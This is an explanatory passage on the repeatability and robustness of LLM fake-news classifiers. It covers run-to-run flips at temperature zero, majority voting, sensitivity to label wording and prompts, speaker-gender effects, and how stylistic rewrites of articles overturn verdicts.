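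At a temperature of 1, verdicts can vary between runs even without a near-tie. A model that gives "fake" a probability of 70% will answer "real" in 30% of runs, so two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Reasoning adds variation because the model also draws each token of its argument at random. OpenAI lets users switch reasoning off in GPT-5.6, but its reference page for the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only reasoning settings from "low" to "max".

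A seed is a number that makes a program's random draws come out the same way each time. Where a vendor accepts one, it helps at temperatures above zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the sampling and leaves the numerical differences in place. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so a seed makes no difference there. Evaluators should check how the interface handles temperature and seed before they describe a run as deterministic, and record the model's exact name and the date.

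### How often answers change in practice

The classic measurements come from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, in which Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The table compares the most stable task with the least stable. In the most stable task, the model decides whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, so there are two labels, as in fake-news detection. The prompts included a few solved examples, but the zero-shot results were about as unstable.

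| Model | Directions: same answer in all ten runs | Directions: same full text in all ten runs | College maths: same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.4% | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% | 46.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 86.0% | 22.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.8% | 50.0% | 7.0% |

Answers changed much less often than the text around them, and tasks that drew longer outputs were less stable. Both findings suggest that verdicts will be more stable if the model outputs only a label. Some of the changes in answers may come from the parser, because Atil and colleagues extracted answers with many hand-written rules, which could have parsed two versions of the same answer differently. The models ran on hosted services, so the group could only guess why the outputs varied. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors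 without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time, which fits the later explanation.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each general-knowledge and medical question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers agreed. Small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of the questions, while three larger ones were consistent on 96% to 99% of the general-knowledge set. The lowest temperature was 0.3 and the program still drew tokens at random, so these figures don't measure greedy decoding. They are closer to what a user gets from an interface that doesn't allow a temperature of zero.

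The results also show that average accuracy can stay fairly stable while individual answers change. Llama-3-8B-instruct was consistent on 79% of the general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on only 50% at 1.0, but its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. This can happen because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. A publisher whose story the model has flagged is concerned with that verdict, not the model's average accuracy.

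Fewer tests have looked at actual fact-checking. Mirza's group asked the 2023 GPT models about each statement five times, and at temperature zero the verdicts were highly consistent. They were less consistent for statements from after the models' training data ended, which is a drawback for checking news because it is mostly about recent events.

### Lai's rerun

In Lai's main test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labelled 249 of 1,421 real entertainment articles as fake. Lai reran only those 249 in a later session, where 94 (37.8%) changed label and 155 were again labelled "fake". The 37.8% therefore applies only to the model's false positives, not to all the articles tested.

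The 37.8% in Lai's rerun is the share of false positives whose label changed, and the flip rate over all the articles could be much lower. Choosing articles by their first label selects unstable ones. Suppose an article has a 20% chance of being called fake on any run. If it is called fake the first time, it has an 80% chance of changing on the next run. If it is called real the first time, the chance is only 20%. Lai's rerun included only articles that were called fake the first time.

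The 94 changed labels amount to 6.6% of the 1,421 articles. This is a minimum for the overall flip rate, because Lai did not rerun the 1,172 articles that the model had called real, and some of those might have become "fake". If the flips were due to chance and nothing else had changed between the sessions, about as many should go in each direction, for a total of about 188 flips, or 13% of the articles. The false-positive rate would then stay near 17.5%. If instead the model or the way DeepSeek served it had changed, all the flips could be from "fake" to "real", and the false-positive rate would have fallen to 10.9%. Distinguishing between these explanations would require rerunning all 1,421 articles.

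Long reasoning can't explain the result, since the prompt asked for the label first and the one-sentence rationale last. Rounding alone also seems unlikely to explain it. The shifts that Fu and colleagues measured were mostly tiny, so the two labels would have to be almost exactly tied on many articles. But their models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2 and ran on a single processor, so their measurements may not apply here, and a change on DeepSeek's side is only a guess.

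Lai did the rerun to test whether a different prompt, which cast the model as a fact-checker of entertainment news, would reduce the false positives. Comparing the new prompt's labels with those from the earlier run would have been misleading, because the unchanged prompt "corrected" 37.8% of the errors when Lai ran it again. Lai therefore ran both prompts on all 249 misclassified articles in the same session and compared the labels article by article. Of the 155 articles that the old prompt still called fake, the new one labelled 77 (49.7%) as real.

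This same-session paired comparison removes the effect of changes between sessions, such as a model update, but doesn't fully remove the selection effect. The 155 articles were again selected because one run labelled them fake, and another run of the old prompt might also have labelled some of them real. Running the old prompt twice in that session would have shown how much of the 49.7% was due to the new wording.

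Lee, Tian and colleagues, by contrast, got identical labels when they repeated calls on the same Reddit comment. They ran their three commercial models through command-line tools that don't expose a temperature setting. They don't report how many comments they repeated or how often, so they could have missed a flip rate of a few per cent. Classifying comments is also a different task from judging whether a story is true. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models because a vendor might store answers and reuse them, which would look like perfect consistency.

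### Voting over several runs

A common remedy is to run the classifier several times and take the most frequent label. If each of five independent runs has a chance $r$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$P=\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,r^{j}(1-r)^{5-j}$$

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
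| 0.3 | 0.16 |

Voting makes the model's usual answer come up more often, whether or not that answer is correct, so it can reinforce a bias while reducing noise. Suppose a model classifies 100 genuine celebrity stories. It has a 0.6 chance of answering "real" on half of them and a 0.3 chance on the other half, where the subject matter biases it towards "fake". A single run gets 45 right on average. The majority of five runs gets about 42, because the gain on the first half is smaller than the loss on the second.

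The formula also assumes independent runs, but five calls at temperature zero are not independent. Their outputs are usually nearly identical, so voting can correct few errors. In Mirza's test, using the majority of five answers instead of a single answer changed F1 by only about half a point at temperature zero, and voting generally helped only at temperatures above 1.

Voting over repeated runs is even less useful for one-word verdicts. With enough runs at a temperature of 1, the most frequent label will be the one the model gives the higher probability, and greedy decoding finds that label in a single run. Voting makes more sense if the model reasons before answering or if the interface doesn't allow a temperature of zero.

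The split of the votes can be more useful than the majority verdict, since an editor can send three-to-two results to a person. But even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models that Pinhanez's group tested, was consistent on 98% of the general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all the questions.

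## Do verdicts survive changes that should not matter?

Verdicts often change when they should not. When researchers rewrote Chinese news posts in three different ways without changing the claims, the rewrites overturned between 38% and 63% of the correct verdicts of four small models. Changing the label names or the prompt can move a score by ten points or more, and can reverse the ranking of two models. A speaker's gender has a much smaller average effect, although the published figures make it look larger because they include ordinary run-to-run variation.

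A verdict is repeatable if the same input gets the same label again. It is robust if the label stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect whether the news is true. Neither property makes a verdict correct, because a program that labels every story "fake" is perfectly repeatable and robust but wrong about every real story.

In *MANTIS* (2026), a study of rewritten news, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and macro-F1 together imply that it gave the same label to about 94% of the original GossipCop articles. Half of those articles were fake, and it classified only 54% of them all correctly. Its near-constant labeling helps explain why the rewrites overturned only 10% of its correct verdicts, the second-lowest rate among seven prompted models.

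A good classifier must also react to changes that do matter. *NumPert* (2025) tests both abilities by altering the numbers in true claims, which makes some claims false and leaves others true. A model that ignores numbers would pass the test with harmless alterations but fail the one where the alterations make the claims false.

### Separating sensitivity from noise

Some of the labels that change when an evaluator rewords a prompt might have changed anyway, since more than a third of DeepSeek-V3.2's false positives changed when Lai reran an identical prompt. To find out how much the wording matters, the evaluator can run each prompt twice in the same session and compare the share of labels that change between prompts with the share that change between identical runs.

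Suppose the model calls an article "fake" with probability $p$ under the old prompt and $q$ under the new one, and that all runs are independent. Two runs of the old prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the new one with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each disagrees with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2}=(p-q)^2$$

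If a model gives an article a particular label with probability $p = 0.7$ under one prompt and $q = 0.5$ under another, the labels differ between prompts 50% of the time. But two runs of the same prompt already differ 46% of the time on average, so the new wording accounts for only 4 percentage points, or $(p - q)^2$.

Flip rates are poor at revealing small shifts because a shift adds only its square to the flip rate. A prompt that made every article 10 percentage points more likely to be called fake would add only 1 point. The shift would show up clearly in the share of articles labelled fake, because noise flips about as many labels in one direction as in the other. But that share stays the same if a prompt pushes some articles towards "fake" and equally many towards "real", so an evaluator needs both measures.

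If identical runs always agree, the edit must have caused the flips, but not necessarily through its meaning. When the two labels are almost tied for an article, any edit might flip the verdict, even an extra line break. The flip rate after a meaningless edit is therefore a better baseline than the flip rate between identical runs.

### Label names and prompt wording

Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, measured the noise before they changed the labels. Their models, GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMA-OA, are now history, and the task was to recognise tweets that contain a complaint. In five runs of the same prompt, LLaMA-OA's answers were identical and GPT-3.5's agreed about 99% of the time. The group then replaced the word "complaint" in the labels:

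| Label, and its negation | GPT-3.5 accuracy | LLaMA-OA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| Grievance | 87.3% | 82.3% |
| Dissatisfaction | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| Discontent | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Criticism | 80.4% | 76.7% |

With two labels, each flip changes the number of right answers by one, so the flip rate is at least as large as the change in accuracy. Replacing "complaint" with "discontent" therefore flipped at least 25% of LLaMA-OA's labels, far more than noise could explain. Moving the instruction from before the tweet to after it lowered LLaMA-OA's accuracy from 80.1% to 65.5%.

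Not all of these flips are faults, because the words aren't exact synonyms. A tweet can criticise someone without complaining. "Fake", "false" and "unreliable" also differ in meaning. Satire is false without being meant to deceive, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. An evaluator who swaps such labels partly changes the question.

Changing the label words seemed to make almost no difference in one test with actual fake-news labels. In *Collaborative Evolution*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrieved unlabelled news similar to each test item, labelled it at random and put it in the prompt as examples. The test was therefore not zero-shot, and it varied the labels on the examples rather than those in the answer. Accuracy was 58.9% with "real" and "fake", 59.8% with "true" and "false", 60.4% with "reliable" and "unreliable", and 60.8% with "convincing" and "incredible". Zhou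 and colleagues think synonyms work better because the model is less likely to copy a label from an example. But the range is under two points, or about 27 of 1,426 items, which is weak evidence for any ranking of the words.

Judging by the precision and recall from the same test, the model gave the positive label to about 70% of the items when the examples said "real" or "fake", and to about 60% when they said "convincing" or "incredible". At least 9% of the verdicts must have changed, although accuracy hardly moved. Some of that change could be noise or the luck of the random labels, since there is no rerun to compare with.

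The order of the labels can also matter. Ramesh, Gursale and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Identifying types of Misinformation on Reddit*, asked three small models to sort posts into true, satire, misleading and imposter content, and tried all 24 orders of the four labels. Accuracy varied with the order, and varied least for Mistral-7B. The size of the effect is unclear because the results were published only as a heat map. One model also scored just 27% with the ordinary zero-shot prompt, little better than guessing. With only two labels, "real" and "fake", an evaluator can easily test both orders.

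**Labels that explain the task.** More specific labels can help a great deal, as Lee, Tian and colleagues found when classifying Reddit comments about false claims. They first used the same three labels, such as "spreads misinformation", for every topic. Then they wrote six labels for each topic and mapped the answers back to the three classes. For a false story about a couple said to own almost all of California's water, the six included "outrage", "endorse" and "fact-check".

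One of their models was BART-MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scores each label by how well a sentence containing that label follows from the comment. The new labels raised its macro-F1 from 0.31 to 0.54 on the water story, but by only 0.03 on a health claim and 0.002 on an immigration claim. The commercial models' scores, with the general labels and then the specific ones, were just as uneven:

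| Model | Water | Health | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.41 → 0.54 |

Haiku beat Sonnet on all three topics with the general labels and lost on all three with the specific ones. Testing only one set of labels could have led researchers to recommend the wrong model. Noise is unlikely to explain the reversal, because repeated calls gave identical labels.

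However, the specific labels also gave the models more information about the task. Lee, Tian and colleagues chose them after reading the annotated comments, and on the water story their annotators had counted angry comments about billionaires as spreading the claim. A model can't infer that rule from "spreads misinformation", but "outrage" comes close to describing it. Similarly, a LIAR prompt explaining that half-true statements count as real should change the verdicts. The gains therefore show how much a vague label can hurt performance, rather than how sensitive models are to irrelevant changes.

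Lai tried four prompts to stop models from calling genuine celebrity news fake. One reminded the model that celebrity events can often be verified, another told it to identify the factual claims first, and another combined the two. The remaining prompt, which worked best in a pilot on DeepSeek-V3.2, told the model to act as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and to judge only the article's specific claims.

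In the previous section's same-session comparison, this expert prompt corrected about half of DeepSeek-V3.2's remaining false positives. The improvement is probably more than noise, since Lai reports a paired test with $p<0.001$. If that test covered all 249 rerun articles, noise should have flipped about as many labels towards "fake" as away from it. The new prompt also didn't simply make the model more lenient, since DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 53.9% of fake entertainment articles with it and 51.3% without it, a difference that was not significant.

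With GPT-5.2, none of the four prompts helped. Lai used 44 articles, of which the model called 33 fake with the ordinary prompt:

| Prompt | Corrected, out of 33 | New false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news is verifiable | 2 | 8 |
| Identify the claims first | 0 | 3 |
| Both instructions | 1 | 7 |
| Expert fact-checker | 3 | 7 |

The prompts may not have caused the new errors. If Lai chose the 44 articles because GPT-5.2 had previously called them fake, as with the DeepSeek pilot, then the other 11 had flipped to "real" on a rerun and could easily flip back. But noise can't explain the low number of corrections. A prompt that halves one model's false positives may do almost nothing for another, so anyone who changes models needs to test the prompt again.

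### The speaker's gender

Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested a change that clearly shouldn't affect the verdict, the gender of the speaker's job title. For 8,243 LIAR statements, they wrote the title in neutral, male and female forms, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". They left out statements that revealed the speaker's gender in other ways. The share of statements that received different labels across the three versions ranged from 9.79% with Qwen-3 14B to 35.13% with Llama-3.2 3B.

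The figures don't establish the group's conclusion that gender presentation alone causes substantial instability. At the models' default settings, labels could differ even between identical prompts, and the group doesn't report how often its five runs of each version agreed. The raw answers would be enough to calculate this, since five runs give ten pairs of answers to the same prompt for each version.

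Comparing three versions instead of two also raises the share of statements with any disagreement. When three answers with two possible labels aren't all the same, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so this share is always one and a half times the average pairwise flip rate. For Llama-3.2 3B, the pairwise rates were 23.1% to 23.6%, which gives the overall 35%. A model that gave its usual label 86.5% of the time on every statement would also give differing labels on about 35% of statements if it received the same prompt three times.

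If the job title had no effect and the flips were only noise, all three pairs would have about the same flip rate. That is nearly true of Llama-3.2 3B but not of GPT-4.1 Mini, whose labels differed on about 6.5% of statements between the male and female versions, 10.4% between neutral and male, and 10.9% between neutral and female. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender words trigger the model's safety training and make its answers more consistent. A simpler possibility is that the model reacts to odd phrasing, since most of the original titles were neutral and many of the gendered versions just add a word, as in "Male Judge". Comparing the male and female versions is the fairer test of gender, and GPT-4.1 Mini's labels changed least in that comparison.

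Five of the six models showed small but real net shifts, where noise alone should leave the net near zero. Gemma-3 12B had the largest, calling 3.3 percentage points more statements false with a male title than with a neutral one, and 2.3 points more than with a female one. Llama-3.1 8B showed nearly the same pattern. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 14B leaned the other way, with a difference of less than a point between male and female titles. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant lean.

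These averages could hide larger effects on individual statements if a title pushes some towards "true" and others towards "false". One of the group's examples is the false statement that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves. GPT-4.1 Mini called it false when the speaker was a "Judge" or "Female Judge", but true when the speaker was a "Male Judge". Each verdict is the majority of five runs, which can be as narrow as three to two, so the difference might be due to chance.

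### Rewriting the article

Rewriting has by far the largest effect in these studies. *MANTIS* used language models to change an article's writing style, its emotional tone or its framing, meaning whether it reads as public information or as a bid for attention. Fake articles became more like sober mainstream news. Real ones became more like a tabloid, more emotional, or more eager for clicks and shares. The instructions prohibited any change to facts, sources, numbers or degree of certainty. These are the macro-F1 scores, in per cent:

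| Dataset and model | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo21, mean of four small models | 69.45 | 51.94 | 50.76 | 45.71 |
| PolitiFact, Qwen2.5-72B | 79.50 | 59.09 | 66.51 | 53.35 |
| PolitiFact, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.41 | 60.92 | 58.40 | 56.76 |
| GossipCop, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.93 | 46.51 | 48.42 | 44.12 |
| GossipCop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.46 | 50.16 | 51.32 | 49.69 |

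The Weibo21 test used 1,350 posts, half of them fake. The PolitiFact test had only 90 articles, so its scores are less precise, but the drops are too large for a few articles to explain. The drops also show that the problem isn't limited to small models.

*MANTIS* doesn't report a rerun baseline either, but the omission matters less here. When the two classes are equally common, random flips can pull accuracy down towards 50% but not below it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Weibo21 fell from 67% to 36% when the framing changed, so the new framing must have steered the model towards the wrong label.

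A model that keeps its verdict under one kind of rewrite may change it under another. On GossipCop, Llama-3.1-8B had 41 correct verdicts that only the style change overturned, 42 that only the emotional change overturned, and 82 that only the framing change overturned. There is also little warning of these errors, since Singh's group found that small models stayed confident on restyled articles they got wrong.

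Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, also found that changing the emotional tone flips verdicts. Fake news passed as real more often after a neutral rewrite than after a positive or negative one. In their test, fine-tuned detectors scored higher than prompted models before the rewrites but lost more. In *MANTIS*, however, fine-tuned BERT lost at most about 5 points on PolitiFact, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost up to 24. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning makes a detector more robust.

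### Why Lai found so little

Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 genuine entertainment articles in the style of hard news. If the models distrusted the articles because of their style, the rewrites should have removed false positives:

| Model | Called fake before | Called fake after | Corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
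| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its label on 6 of the 50 articles (12%). Rerunning the unaltered articles might have produced about as many changes, since Lai's other rerun implies a flip rate of at least 6.6% and perhaps 13%. GPT-5.2 seemed more inclined to label the altered articles fake, with seven changes in that direction and two in the other, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

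The direction of the rewrites explains much of the difference between the two studies. *MANTIS* made every article look more like the opposite class, which gives a model that relies on style the most chances to fail. Lai made real articles look more respectable, which could only help such a model. There were also few errors to correct, because three of the four models had labelled at most 5 of the 50 articles fake. Lai's test is decent evidence that style isn't the main reason for false positives on celebrity news, but it doesn't show that the same models would recognise a fake article written like a news agency report, or a true one written like a tabloid story.

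The rewrites may also have changed the evidence. Lai's articles shrank from 231 words to 139 on average, and by an automatic measure only about half of the names of people, places and organisations remained. In a check of ten rewrites, nine kept the key facts. But a closed-book model may recognise a true story by the details that were lost, such as a date or a spokesperson's name. Losing them could have cancelled out any benefit from the more sober style.

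*MANTIS* controlled the content more strictly. Two people compared 60 rewrites with the originals and found that 58 had kept the factual claims. With so small a sample, the true share of rewrites that altered claims could be as high as 11%. Even that would not explain the drop of 15 to 22 points in the four models' average accuracy on Weibo21.

Changing a text's style can change the evidence even when the claims stay the same. A model that can't look anything up has only the text, and style is some evidence of whether the text is true. A post that begs readers to share it may well be false more often than one that doesn't, so a careful person with no other information might also trust it less. So the models' reaction isn't irrational. But the author controls the style, and a fabricator can now change it with one prompt.

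The rewrites also differ from the originals in that a language model wrote them all, so some verdicts may have changed because the classifier reacted to machine-written prose. An evaluator can check this by having the same model paraphrase each article without changing its tone. If these paraphrases change nearly as many verdicts as the tabloid versions do, the tabloid style is not the main cause. Evaluators can also make fake articles more sensational and real ones more sober, which should make a classifier that relies on style more accurate. They should report results for real and fake articles separately, because missing a sober fake does a different kind of harm from flagging a lurid true story.
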